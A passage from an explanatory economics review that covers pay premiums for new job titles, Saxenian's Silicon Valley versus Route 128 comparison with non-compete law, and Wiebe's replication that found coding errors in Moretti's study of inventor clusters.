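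The US Census Bureau keeps an index of some 35,000 job titles and updates it roughly every ten years. It added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Autor and colleagues took the job descriptions that about 18 million workers wrote in census surveys in 2011 and 2014–23, and used software to match each one with the closest title in the index. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers held jobs with titles that had appeared since 1970.

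Workers with new job titles earned about 16 per cent more than others on average, but most of that gap arose because new titles are common in higher-paid occupations, such as technical and managerial work. When Autor and colleagues compared people of similar age and education in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium was 1.8 per cent, or about $1,100 a year on a salary of $60,000.

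The premium is larger for newer titles, and larger again for titles linked to technology:

| When the title entered the index | All new work | Technology-linked | Other new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | 0.2% | −1.3% |

Across all ages, new job titles linked to technology paid 3.8 per cent extra, and other new titles paid 1.0 per cent extra. Autor and colleagues used a language model to classify the titles. It classed "wind turbine erector" as linked to technology, for example, but not "drama therapist". People agreed with the model on 95 of 100 titles.

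All the pay figures in the table come from 2011–23, so the table doesn't follow one group of jobs through time. Titles from the 1970s may never have paid much extra. The researchers point out that the premium is lower for older titles in both the technology column and the other one, and that it would be a coincidence if the newest jobs of both kinds had started out better paid than the older ones did. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the premium fades with time. If it does, the cause could be that more people learned the skill or that employers stopped wanting it.

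The sources also differ slightly on how long the technology premium lasts. MIT's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of the research, describes it as more persistent than the premium on other new work. The technology premium falls faster in percentage points, from 9.1 to 3.9 between the newest titles and the next group, but it keeps a larger share of its initial value. Both premiums have disappeared by the oldest group.

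Autor and colleagues traced 1.8 million individual workers through the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Those who had done new work in 1940 earned about 1 per cent more in 1950 than similar workers, whether or not they were still in new work. This is weak evidence that they had learned something of lasting value, because the difference fell to 0.7 per cent and was barely distinguishable from zero once the researchers also accounted for pay in 1940.

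Koll and colleagues find that a new job title alone brings no pay premium. In adverts from 2020 to 2024, jobs with a new title but no new skills offered 0.3 per cent less than comparable jobs. Jobs with new skills offered 2.2 per cent more under an old title and 3.6 per cent more under a new one. This weakens the job title as a measure, but it fits the scarce-expertise explanation rather well, because employers seem to pay for what the worker can do.

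### Who gets new work, and where

Workers in new jobs tend to be younger and better educated. Within the same occupation, industry and county, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold new work than people who stopped at high school. Non-college workers also get new work, but the kind has changed. Factory and clerical jobs made up more than 40 per cent of their new work around 1950 and now make up less than a quarter. Health and personal services, which usually pay less, have overtaken them.

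New work is also more common in some places than others. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009), Jeffrey Lin, an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, studied 363 American regions using job titles added to official lists by 1977, 1991 and 2000. Among similar workers, those in regions that had begun the decade with more graduates and a wider variety of industries were more likely to be in new work. A typical difference between regions in graduate share raised the chance by about 0.6 percentage points, and a typical difference in industrial variety raised it by 0.2 points. These effects are modest but not trivial, since Lin estimated that only 4 to 8 per cent of workers were in new work in each period. Population density had no clear effect once he allowed for education and variety.

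Variety may help because people create new kinds of work by combining methods they have seen in different local industries, an idea from the urban writer Jane Jacobs. Lin also suggests that varied industries give a new occupation more potential employers. In his results, variety mattered mainly in smaller cities, perhaps because nearly all big cities already have a wide mix of industries.

Lin interprets the pattern as a gain from agglomeration, but concedes that his data can't separate this from the explanation in Beaudry and colleagues' model, where cheap graduates would be enough to produce it. The people most suited to new work may also have moved to these places, though recent movers between states showed much the same pattern as other people. Lin had to estimate how many people did new work, so he assumed that if a tenth of the job titles in an occupation were new, a tenth of its workers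 did new work. Autor and colleagues later found that this method overstates new work, giving about a third of workers where their own count gave 18.3 per cent. Their data confirm that new work is more common in urban areas, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points after the full set of controls.

The kind of new work varies with density more than the total does. In preliminary results, Autor and Salomons (2019), in *New Frontiers*, divided new jobs into three groups:

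- "Frontier" jobs involve making, installing or maintaining new technology, and paid more than 30 per cent above average.
- "Wealth" jobs serve affluent customers, as sommeliers and personal trainers do, and paid about the average.
- "Last-mile" jobs are what remains of nearly automated tasks, such as data entry, and paid 20 per cent below average.

Frontier and wealth jobs were more common in dense commuting zones. Last-mile jobs were slightly more common in less dense ones, probably because firms can do this work by phone or computer from somewhere cheaper. A rural region could therefore gain new technology-related jobs and still fall behind on pay.

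*The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software*, a 2026 study of programming skills across IT hubs, found that most new skills emerge in established hubs, especially in cities that already have many related skills. But having related skills mattered somewhat less for the birth of a new skill than for the arrival of an existing one. This leaves outsiders a little more room before it is clear which skills a technology requires.

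### Whether the first places stay ahead

A region's early lead in research and other high-skill jobs mostly lasts for around four decades. In jobs that use the technology, the lead shrinks sooner. A lagging region can expect to gain some of those jobs eventually, but a larger share of them will be low-skill, and the pay premium may have gone by then. Technology-linked job titles from the 1970s pay almost nothing extra today. This comparison of timing is rough because Kalyani and colleagues date technologies by patents, while Autor and colleagues date jobs by census titles.

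These places may be ahead for reasons other than having been first. Detroit pioneered hybrid vehicles because the car makers were already there, and it would probably have many of the hybrid jobs even if the patents had come from Ohio. Kalyani and colleagues partly address this by comparing a region's jobs in technologies it pioneered with its jobs in technologies it did not. This controls for San Jose's general strength in technology, but not for a local industry that attracted both the patents and the jobs.

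The pay premium on new work is also too small to explain much of the gap between rich and poor regions. If 25 per cent of workers in one region and 15 per cent in another are in new work, a premium of 1.8 per cent raises average pay in the first region by less than 0.2 per cent relative to the second. Even if all the extra jobs were recent and technology-linked, the difference would be about 1 per cent, far smaller than San Jose's lead over the average commuting zone. Most of a gap that large must come from the mix of occupations, the people who hold them, and any effect of the new jobs on other workers' pay.

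A rich region may also stay ahead because it keeps getting the next technology. Hassan and colleagues built a model on this idea. The most common age of a technology in use is 34 years in the densest American cities and 48 in the less dense half, so the dense cities have more of the young technologies that need graduates. NBER reports that the model accounts for 6.2 of the 8.7 percentage points by which the urban lead in the college premium grew between 1980 and 2005. About 25 to 30 new technologies appeared each year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. With fewer arriving, the college premium in the model stops rising and the rest of the country has time to catch up. The model's fit to the past makes this explanation plausible, but other explanations could fit as well.

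The pioneer's lead may not extend to early adopters. Kalyani and colleagues identify pioneer locations by their patents, so a town that bought a technology early but invented nothing does not count as one. Being near a pioneer location brings some benefit, since areas within 100 miles also start with more than their expected share of the jobs. Otherwise, an early adopter's advantage would lie mainly in jobs that use the technology, and those jobs spread fastest. A programme that gets local firms to adopt a few years early could still be worthwhile, but its planners shouldn't count on a forty-year lead.

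## How firms and engineers share knowledge: Silicon Valley and Route 128

A region that pioneers a technology usually keeps much of the research work for decades, but Boston's computer industry did not. Companies along Route 128, the ring road around the city, led the market for minicomputers, which were cheap enough for a single department to buy. By the end of the 1980s they had lost their lead in computers to Silicon Valley. In her 1994 book, *Regional Advantage*, AnnaLee Saxenian explained why two clusters with similar skills had fared so differently. She condensed the argument in an article, *Inside-Out* (1996).

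### Similar beginnings, different results

Both regions grew out of military spending and university research after the Second World War, with Stanford at the centre of one and MIT at the centre of the other. In 1975 they had about the same number of technology jobs. Saxenian gives these figures for what happened next:

| | Silicon Valley | Route 128 |
|---|---|---|
| New technology jobs, 1975–1990 | about 150,000 | about 50,000 |
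| Electronics exports, 1990 | over $11 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Companies among the 100 fastest-growing US electronics firms, 1990 | 39 | 4 |
| Sales of public companies started in the 1980s, end of decade | over $22 billion | $2 billion |
| Venture capital received in the 1980s (northern California and Massachusetts) | $9 billion | $3 billion |

Massachusetts was a net exporter of venture capital, so Boston did not lack investors. The state's funds raised about $4 billion, and companies there received 75 per cent as much, or about $3 billion. Northern California's funds raised about $7 billion, and companies there received 130 per cent as much, or about $9 billion.

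Economists had treated both regions as textbook examples of Marshall's gains from clustering, so closeness between firms can't by itself explain why Route 128 fell behind Silicon Valley. Crowding can cancel those gains, but Silicon Valley was more crowded, so crowding should have slowed it first.

Saxenian also rejects several simpler explanations. Land, offices and staff all cost more in Silicon Valley, and taxes were about the same. Companies in both regions had been moving routine manufacturing to low-wage places since the 1960s. Route 128 did depend more on defence contracts, but its electronics industry began to shrink in 1984, when the value of those contracts was still rising, and later defence cuts made the decline worse.

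### The network and the self-sufficient firm

Saxenian argues that the two regions organised the same industry in different ways. In Silicon Valley's regional network, companies specialised in a few things and bought the rest from their neighbours. Engineers changed employers often and stayed in touch with former colleagues, so they heard early about new techniques and failed projects.

Many of these ties went back to one chip maker, Fairchild Semiconductor. In an earlier article, *Institutions and the Growth of Silicon Valley*, Saxenian traces close to forty of the Valley's 1960s semiconductor start-ups to Fairchild. At an industry conference in 1969, fewer than two dozen of the 400 people present had never worked for the company. By the 1970s, staff turnover in the Valley's small technology firms was close to 60 per cent a year. One executive told Saxenian that people often rang him about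 a technical problem he had solved seven or eight years before.

Engineers who left chip makers also started companies that made ovens, cameras and testing machines for chip production. New chip makers could buy this equipment instead of developing it, which made starting a company cheaper.

The Pentagon encouraged sharing as well. When it helped pay for a new product, it required a licence that let other companies use the invention in government work. It also wanted a second supplier for important parts, and the first supplier typically had to pass on its production methods.

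Along Route 128, large companies made most of what they needed themselves, kept their work secret and expected staff to stay. Starr (1995), reviewing Saxenian's book, notes that colleagues there frowned on people who left for another firm, and even more on those who left for a start-up. He adds that Stanford involved local firms in its activities more than MIT did.

A self-sufficient company does well when products change slowly, because it can spread the cost of its factories over long production runs. It struggles when every component is improving at once. Suppose a computer has five main parts, each made by a different department, and each department has an 80 per cent chance of matching the best outside supplier in any year. The chance that all five do so in the same year is only about one in three. A company that buys its parts can choose the best supplier of each, but its rivals can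 buy the same parts.

### Apollo and Sun

Saxenian tests the argument by comparing two pairs of companies. In 1980 Apollo Computer, on Route 128, pioneered the engineering workstation, a powerful desktop computer for technical work. Sun Microsystems started in Silicon Valley two years later with a product that most accounts rate as inferior.

Apollo's founder, William Poduska, brought his whole management team from Prime, an established minicomputer maker. Apollo designed its own processor and used its own operating system, so its machines were incompatible with everyone else's. Sun's founders, all in their twenties, doubted that customers would accept a custom computer from a group of graduate students. They chose UNIX, an operating system that other makers could also use, published their specifications and bought in almost all their parts. Competitors were free to copy a Sun workstation,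 but by the time they did, Sun was selling the next one. Sun released four generations in five years, at half the price of Apollo's machines.

Apollo turned down an advanced processor from MIPS, a Silicon Valley company, and in 1986 committed 30 per cent of its research budget to developing its own. The resulting chip was no faster than the one it could have bought two years earlier. Apollo fell behind Sun in 1987, and when Hewlett-Packard bought it in 1989, it was fourth in the market it had created.

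Sun's location helped because hundreds of specialist suppliers were nearby. Jeffrey Kalb, an engineer who left Route 128 to start a company in the Valley, thought that being there could cut the time needed to bring a product to market by 20 to 30 per cent. But MIPS was willing to sell to Apollo from across the country. Apollo's trouble was at least partly that it didn't want to buy, a mistake it could have made in any location.

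### Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard

The second pair was older and much larger. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), on Route 128, and Hewlett-Packard (HP), in Silicon Valley, each had about $13 billion in revenue in 1990, but HP earned $771 million that year while DEC lost $95 million.

Hewlett-Packard (HP) in Silicon Valley and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) on Route 128 both began the 1980s making minicomputers and most of the parts inside them. HP then started buying metalwork, plastics and machining from other firms, and made its own circuit factories compete with outside suppliers for its orders. It also worked with Weitek, a tiny neighbouring firm that designed very fast chips. Weitek was already making its chips in HP's factory when HP's engineers suggested adapting the designs to HP's more advanced production process. The two firms signed a three-year agreement that gave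 HP better chips for its workstations and gave Weitek a large customer and access to a modern factory.

DEC was slower to change. In 1985 its founder, Ken Olsen, was still calling personal computers "snake oil". That year HP bet its computer business on RISC, a new kind of processor that workstation makers were adopting. DEC did not release its own RISC processor until 1992, the year Olsen had to resign after a quarterly loss of $2.8 billion.

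The best evidence in this pair comes from inside DEC, which also had a laboratory in Palo Alto, because comparing its two sites removes differences between companies. The Palo Alto engineers developed advanced RISC and UNIX technology in the early 1980s, but headquarters largely ignored it. Insiders thought that Sun and MIPS, whose engineers heard about the work at local meetings, gained more from it than DEC did. Tom Furlong, who managed workstation projects for DEC on both coasts, told Saxenian that the same job took twice as long in Massachusetts because he had to use DEC's internal suppliers. His testimony is useful but not neutral, since he had moved west and later left DEC for a Silicon Valley company.

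HP's history complicates the argument. It was about as self-sufficient as DEC in 1980, so being in Silicon Valley had not by itself made it an open company. DEC also employed almost 20 per cent of Route 128's technology workers, while HP employed 8 per cent of Silicon Valley's. An employer as large as DEC will hurt its region when it makes mistakes, whatever the local habits are.

Both pairs also match a Silicon Valley winner with a Route 128 loser. A fuller test would include Valley companies that shared knowledge freely and still failed, and Boston companies that shared little and prospered. Saxenian concedes that a few companies cannot represent two regional economies.

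### Whether Silicon Valley simply had the better product

In *Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence*, Kenney and von Burg (1999) argued that the two regions diverged because they specialised in different technologies. Silicon Valley made semiconductors, which could go into almost anything from telephones to cars, while Route 128 made minicomputers, which had far fewer uses. After William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, moved to Palo Alto, each new use for chips created an opening for another local start-up. Economists use the term path dependence for cases like this, where an early accident shapes what follows.

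Saxenian replied in the same journal with *Comment on Kenney and von Burg* (1999), objecting that they had identified the right technology only after seeing which region won. Route 128 also had chip expertise, including the chip maker Analog Devices and DEC, which designed advanced processors. Transitron, an early Route 128 semiconductor company, lost its lead to Fairchild and other start-ups in the 1950s, when both regions were working on the same technology.

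Saxenian also pointed to computer networking, where the decisive events came after her book. Route 128 had at least ten networking start-ups, some with better sales than their western rivals, but by the mid-1990s Silicon Valley's Cisco, 3Com and Ascend dominated the field. This is better evidence than the original pairs because she had not built her theory to fit it. However, one of the losing firms, Chipcom, counts against her theory because it had deliberately organised itself as an open, networked company and still missed a major change in the technology.

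The two explanations can be combined. Route 128's companies were already secretive and self-sufficient while they were growing fast, so those habits alone cannot explain why the decline came in the 1980s. Kenney and von Burg's account fits the timing, because personal computers and workstations were then taking over the minicomputer's market. Saxenian's account better explains why Route 128 had so little success with the products that replaced minicomputers, even though Apollo, a Route 128 company, had a two-year start in workstations.

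Kenney's later work, *The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions*, treats local culture as both a cause and a result of local business. Engineers in Silicon Valley may have learned to change jobs and share advice because the chip industry kept creating new companies to join. If so, a region that wanted the same culture would need a growing industry first.

### The law on changing jobs

Saxenian attributed the job-hopping to business culture. Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) argues that the culture itself came from the law. Many American employers ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to join or start a competing firm for a set period after leaving. Courts in Massachusetts enforced these promises, while California had refused to since the 1870s, long before the state had a technology industry.

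California's ban on non-competes matters because companies would be unlikely to allow job-hopping voluntarily. Each would like to hire its rivals' engineers while keeping its own. If non-competes were enforceable, every company would use them, and engineers would rarely move. Under the ban, all the companies could learn from each other's former staff.

A passage from Saxenian's book, which Providence Business News quotes in a column on non-competes, fits this account. Silicon Valley companies tried suing people who left, but the cases dragged on or were inconclusive, and most companies came to accept high turnover. On Route 128, the minicomputer maker Data General repeatedly sued former employees. A culture that tolerates departures might well develop where suing does not work.

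In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer used monthly survey data to compare how often workers changed employers. College-educated men in the Valley's computer industry did so more often than those in computer clusters outside California. The researchers found no such effect in California's other industries, although the state's ban on non-compete agreements covers those too. The ban may therefore matter only where people can easily use their skills at another firm, as they can when many companies make parts for the same kinds of computer. The researchers cautioned that they could not separate the law's effect from that of local culture.

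A change in Michigan law allowed a better test. The state had banned non-competes in 1905. In 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the old statute and with it the ban, apparently by accident. The official analyses of the bill run to more than twenty pages and do not mention non-competes. Two Michigan employment lawyers said the change took them by surprise.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to track 98,468 inventors who had been active in Michigan, or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes, before Michigan began enforcing them. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company, and compared the trend in Michigan with that in the other states. For example, if moves had risen by 30 per cent in the other states and by 4 per cent in Michigan,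 they would have estimated that the law reduced moves by 20 per cent.

A draft of *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* found that after Michigan began enforcing non-compete agreements, its inventors outside the car industry became 19.8 per cent less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in the comparison states. The effect was stronger for people who worked in a narrow technical field, since most of the companies that could use their skills competed with their employer. The version published in 2009 also found that enforcement reduced mobility.

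This is good evidence that the law affects how often inventors move, though the size of the effect is less certain. Moves in Michigan rose, but less than elsewhere. One of the ten comparison states was California, where a technology boom could have raised job changes for other reasons. Patents also miss any move an inventor makes between filings.

There is less evidence that more movement between employers makes a region grow faster. Marx and colleagues cite work by Toby Stuart and Olav Sorenson, who found that after local biotechnology companies went public or were bought, new ones appeared at a higher rate in states that did not enforce non-competes. In their research review, *Non-compete Agreements*, Marx and Fleming still call the regional evidence thin, and conclude that enforcement generally helps established companies and harms workers and start-ups.

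The most direct result on pay again comes from Michigan. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that after 1985 technical workers there became more likely to switch industry than similar workers in other states, and that those who switched earned less. Some presumably left the field they knew best because a non-compete barred them from it. Enforcing non-competes can therefore lower skilled workers' pay, and a ban on enforcement would mainly benefit the same kind of worker.

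### Boston's recovery

Kenney and von Burg date Route 128's slow decade to roughly 1985–1995, so Saxenian finished her book when the region was near its low point. Greater Boston has since become one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology, with companies such as Biogen, Genzyme and Moderna. In Kalyani and colleagues' count, the Northeast Corridor, which includes Boston, produced as many new technologies as Silicon Valley.

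Saxenian's 1999 reply allowed for such a recovery. She wrote that the region's future was open if the problem lay in how companies managed themselves, whereas Kenney and von Burg's theory offered little hope to a place that had missed the first wave. Biotechnology companies tend to work closely with universities, hospitals and larger drug makers, which is more like the networks she described than the way DEC worked. But Boston also had strong medical research when a new industry needed it, so an explanation based on technology fits just as well. Only the view that Route 128's habits were a permanent feature of New England is hard to reconcile with the recovery.

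The growth of biotechnology in Massachusetts also limits the legal argument, because the state enforced non-competes while the industry grew. It restricted them only in 2018, a change that Hesni (2021) hoped would help ideas flow along Route 128 as they had in Silicon Valley. If Stuart and Sorenson are right, enforcement may have reduced the number of start-ups in Boston, but it did not prevent a major cluster from forming. Biotechnology companies can patent their drugs, so they may also lose less than a computer maker when a scientist leaves.

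### What two cases can show, and what other regions could copy

Route 128 shows that putting skilled people, universities and investors in one place does not guarantee continued growth. But comparing it with Silicon Valley cannot show which of their differences mattered most. The two regions differed in their products, laws, universities' habits and the size of their largest employer, as well as in how companies shared knowledge, and any of these could explain a gap between them. The Michigan studies isolate the effect of the law, though mainly on job changes.

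Saxenian's comparison measures jobs, sales and investment, not what residents earned. Gilson reports that the average wage in Silicon Valley was $43,510 in 1996, against $28,040 nationally. Much of that gap could come from sorting, because the Valley employed so many engineers. Open networks may well have helped to create the jobs that attracted them, but Saxenian's evidence does not show that these networks raised the pay of an engineer or clerk of given ability.

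Governments have often tried to copy the visible parts of Silicon Valley: a research university, a science park and a venture capital fund. Saxenian argued in her earlier article that these efforts rested on a misreading of the Valley's history. The Valley's venture capital came largely from entrepreneurs who had already succeeded there, and by the end of the 1960s the Stanford science park no longer mattered much to new firms. Places that built research facilities and industrial parks mostly ended up with branch plants of large companies. Starr doubted that a government could create a culture of trust and open communication.

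A ban on non-competes is much easier to copy, but Gilson warned against expecting it to produce another Silicon Valley. Companies may spend less on new ideas if the people who develop them can take them to a rival, so he advised states to weigh this risk against the benefits for their existing industries. The number of employers also matters, because an engineer in a town with one software company has no local rival to move to, whatever the law allows.

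A government with money to spend could also copy the Pentagon's contract terms. These terms, which included licences and second-supplier rules, spread technical knowledge among small firms with no prior reason to trust each other, and according to Saxenian the habit of sharing outlasted the contracts. But the Pentagon and NASA were large buyers, purchasing almost $300 million worth of chips nationwide between 1955 and 1968. A large share of those contracts went to Silicon Valley, which already had companies able to fill them.

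## Whether larger clusters make inventors more productive

Saxenian compared two regions, while Moretti asked the narrower question of whether inventors across the United States produce more patents when more people in their field live nearby. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, relied on his study as the main evidence about technology clusters behind its housing policy grants, and hired Michael Wiebe to extend it. Wiebe's post *Moretti replication published in AER* describes how the small extension turned into a list of ten problems with the study.

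### Patents in 895 clusters

Moretti used the 4.2 million US patents filed between 1971 and 2007 and later granted. Patents list inventors' home addresses, so he could see where each inventor lived in any year they filed one. He divided the country into 179 cities with their surrounding areas, and the patents into five research fields. A cluster in his study is one field in one city, such as computer science in Seattle, which makes 895 clusters.

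Most of his results concern 109,846 top inventors, the 10% of inventors with the most patents over the whole period. He focuses on them because they patented often enough to follow, for seven years on average. When several people share a patent, he gives each an equal fraction. Counted this way, top inventors averaged 1.08 patents a year in the years when they patented.

In 2007 the ten largest clusters had 69 per cent of all inventors in computer science, 77 per cent in semiconductors and 59 per cent in biology and chemistry. These shares were higher than in 1971, although email and cheap calls had made it easier to work from anywhere. The San Francisco Bay Area had 26 per cent of the computer science inventors, 867 times as many as the median city, Gainesville in Florida.

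### The elasticity of 0.0676

To find out whether inventors in large clusters produce more, Moretti estimated this equation:

ln(patents) = α × ln(cluster size) + inventor effect + firm effect + city-by-year effect + other effects + error

Patents are counted per inventor per year. Cluster size is the share of the country's inventors in the inventor's field who live in the same city, excluding that inventor. Both variables are in logarithms, so α is the elasticity of patents with respect to cluster size.

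The inventor and firm fixed effects absorb lasting talent and the lasting advantages of working for a particular firm, such as IBM. The city-by-year effect absorbs anything that happens to a whole city in a given year, such as a new airport or a rise in rents. The other effects absorb lasting strengths of a field in a city, such as Stanford's pull on computer scientists, and national trends in each field and technology. This leaves a comparison within cities, such as whether the output of Boston's biologists grew faster than that of its computer scientists when the biology cluster grew faster.

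Moretti estimated α at 0.0676. Since 2 to the power 0.0676 is 1.048, a cluster twice as large goes with about 4.8 per cent more patents per inventor, or roughly one extra patent every twenty years for a typical top inventor. Clusters often differ in size by much more than a factor of two. Moretti calculates that a computer scientist who moved from Gainesville to Richmond, Virginia, would produce 12 per cent more patents. By the same formula, moving from Gainesville to the Bay Area would bring about 58 per cent more.

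He also used the estimate to calculate how much one company raises the output of inventors at other companies nearby. Microsoft raised it by 8 per cent in Seattle because it employed so many of the city's computer science inventors, while the average firm in an average city raised it by about 0.3 per cent. He suggested that governments could use such figures to decide how much to subsidise technology companies, but this would make sense only if α measured cause and effect.

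Including inventor effects made the estimate larger. If large clusters had simply attracted the ablest people, the estimate should have become smaller. Large clusters therefore seem to have drawn slightly less able inventors than small ones, after allowing for other differences.

The controls do not rule out two other explanations. Firms in large clusters may be good at spotting inventors who are about to become more productive and hiring them from smaller places. Or a state may start to subsidise one field, such as biotechnology, which attracts inventors and pays for better equipment. In either case, output and cluster size would rise together without one causing the other. Moretti therefore also drew evidence from a company's collapse, inventors who moved, and an instrumental variable.

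### Kodak's collapse in Rochester

In 1996 Kodak employed about half of all inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital cameras then destroyed the market for film, and by 2007 the number of Kodak inventors in the city had fallen by 84 per cent. Rochester's cluster across all fields shrank by about half compared with other cities. The cause was the worldwide switch to digital cameras, which had little to do with how well other Rochester companies were doing.

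Moretti studied inventors at those other companies, leaving out anyone in photography. He followed 8,215 people across the country who had patented in both 1996 and 2007. The output of those who lived in Rochester in 1996, whether or not they later moved away, fell by 20.6 per cent compared with that of inventors who lived elsewhere.

This is much more than the main estimate predicts. With an elasticity of 0.0676, inventors in a cluster that halves should lose a little under 5 per cent of their productivity. Moretti points out that his estimates are generally larger for inventors with long patenting careers, and everyone in this group had one. But Rochester may also have suffered for reasons unrelated to the size of its cluster. Xerox, another large employer of inventors there, was also struggling in those years. Moretti found a similar result in a simpler comparison without Xerox's inventors,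 and there was still a loss when he excluded technologies that Kodak's suppliers probably worked on.

The remaining weakness is that the evidence comes from one city, Rochester, so anything else that went wrong there between 1996 and 2007 counts as an effect of the cluster. Moretti calls the result consistent with his hypothesis but not direct proof of it.

### Inventors who changed city

Moretti's more general test was an event study of inventors who changed city. Their output did not rise before they moved, which counted against the idea that firms were hiring people who were already improving. Output jumped in the year of the move, and most of the gain remained five years later. He explained the quick increase by noting that research projects in information technology often take only three to six months.

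In his comment on the study, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Wiebe (2026) found that this event study did not use the moves. Moretti's code should have estimated a separate effect for each year around the move. But for the year of the move, it used the inventor's cluster size in every year, including years long before and after. The result for that year therefore roughly repeated the general correlation between cluster size and patents that the event study was supposed to check.

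A proper test is whether inventors whose cluster size changed more also had larger changes in output. Suppose one inventor moves from a cluster of 100 people to one of 1,000, and another moves from 100 people to 110. With an elasticity of 0.0676, the first should produce about 17 per cent more patents and the second less than 1 per cent more. If both produce 10 per cent more, the cause is probably something about moving, such as a better job, rather than cluster size.

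For each inventor who moved, Wiebe calculated the change in average cluster size from before the move to after it. He estimated how output responded to this change in each year and found no effect.

He also admits that this result may mean either that cluster size makes no difference to output or that the data record moves that never happened. In Wiebe's appendix, inventors in Fremont, California, appear under three different area codes, so someone who never left the town could seem to have moved between cities. Mixing false moves with real ones pulls the estimate towards zero, a problem called attenuation. If moving to a larger cluster really raised output by 10 per cent and half of the recorded moves were false, the study would show a gain of around 5 per cent. The number of movers is also modest, with 3,834 inventors in his chart of how much cluster size changed. The corrected test removes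 Moretti's evidence that moving to a larger cluster raises output, but it is not strong evidence that moving makes no difference.

In a related chart, which covers inventors who stayed put as well as those who moved, Moretti's code mistakenly treated an inventor's previous patent year as the year before, even after a long gap. As a result, "five years ago" could mean up to 29 years ago. When Wiebe kept only people observed in eleven consecutive years, the estimates hardly changed, but the sample fell from 56,887 observations to 6,326, and the jump in output became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

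### Laboratories in other cities

Moretti's instrumental variable was meant to deal with local subsidies and similar influences. In 1996, for example, Microsoft had three computer science inventors in Boston and was expanding across the country. That expansion probably added to Boston's cluster, but a subsidy in Boston could not have caused Microsoft's growth in Seattle. For each inventor, Moretti added up how much all the other firms in the local cluster had grown elsewhere in the country, and used the total to predict how the local cluster would change. The resulting elasticity was between 0.042 and 0.063, close to his main estimate.

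The calculation needs each firm's yearly growth, so the code has to subtract last year's figure from this year's for the same city. Wiebe found that the data were not sorted by city, so the code often subtracted one city's figure from another's. Suppose a company's laboratories outside Boston grow from 100 inventors to 120, a rise of 20. If the previous row in the file is for Minneapolis and shows 40 inventors, the code records a rise of 80. After Wiebe corrected the order, the estimated effect of cluster size on patents using the instrument was no longer statistically significant.

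The faulty instrument had passed the usual checks. Its F-statistic was between 40 and 64, far above the customary minimum of ten, and Moretti had found that next year's value of the instrument did not predict this year's output. Neither check could detect that the instrument did not measure what he thought it did.

Neither the corrected event study nor the corrected instrument shows an effect, but they do not prove that there is none. The main estimate is therefore only a correlation, and both explanations Moretti tried to rule out are possible again.

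### More patents, but less cited ones

Companies sometimes file patents on minor ideas to protect themselves in lawsuits. If they do this more often in large clusters, inventors there will look more productive without inventing anything more important. Moretti addressed this by examining citations, since later patents tend to cite the important ones. He found that patents from larger clusters received more citations each, with an elasticity of about 0.09.

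Wiebe traced this result mainly to how Moretti handled patents that nobody cited. Zero has no logarithm, so Moretti added 0.00001 before taking logs. Going from no citations to one therefore raised the logged value by about 11.5, while going from one to a hundred raised it by only 4.6. Inventors in large clusters are a little more likely to be cited at all, and the method magnified that small advantage.

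Any number could have been added instead of 0.00001, and the answer depends heavily on which one:

| Number added before taking logs | Estimated elasticity of citations per patent |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.117 |
| 0.001 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | −0.003 |
| 1 | −0.023 |

Moretti's code also adjusted for team size incorrectly. If two people share one patent that receives ten citations, each should be credited with five citations on one patent, which gives a score of five. The code instead divided the five citations by half a patent and gave each person a score of ten. This favoured people in big teams, who are more common in large clusters.

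Wiebe corrected both problems using Poisson regression, which can handle zeros without adding anything to them. The elasticity reversed sign to −0.077, so patents from a cluster twice as large receive about 5 per cent fewer citations each. He suggests that defensive patenting may be the reason, though he has no direct evidence of why companies filed the patents. A measure based on how closely later patents resemble a patent's text was also lower in larger clusters, but the difference was not statistically significant with the full set of controls.

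Larger clusters may still produce more useful invention per person. When Wiebe weighted patents by their citations, using the same Poisson method, the elasticity of output with respect to cluster size was 0.08, compared with 0.12 for a simple count of patents. On that measure, lower patent quality cancels about a third of larger clusters' advantage.

### Which inventors and which clusters

The correlation itself remained after Wiebe's checks, though it was a little smaller. Moretti's data-preparation program matched patents to companies in a way that produced a slightly different dataset each time it ran. With a stable version, Wiebe estimated an elasticity of 0.0588 instead of 0.0676, which means that doubling cluster size is associated with 4.2 per cent more patents.

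The productivity gain does not hold for all inventors. Among the 90 per cent whom Moretti left out of his main analysis, Wiebe found an elasticity of −0.035, so they patented slightly less in larger clusters. He suggests that crowding may harm the less productive inventors. The contrast is hard to interpret because Moretti chose his top inventors by their number of patents, which is also the outcome he wanted to explain. If large clusters turn some ordinary inventors into prolific ones, those people are counted in the top group, and the remaining inventors in large clusters look less productive.

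Wiebe also found a stronger link in larger clusters. Moretti had reported similar elasticities in small and large clusters, but he had accidentally forced the average number of patents to be equal across them. Without that restriction, Wiebe estimated an elasticity of 0.019 in the smallest quarter of clusters, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.143 in the largest quarter. The corrected figures also imply that the country would lose more by spreading inventors evenly than Moretti estimated, if the elasticity is causal at all.

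### What Wiebe did not challenge

None of the ten problems Wiebe identifies concerns the Rochester case study. It is the only one of Moretti's three supports for a causal reading that remains, although its estimates probably depend on the same unstable data preparation as the rest of the study. The case study now matters more than Moretti intended, since he presented it to introduce the analysis of all cities.

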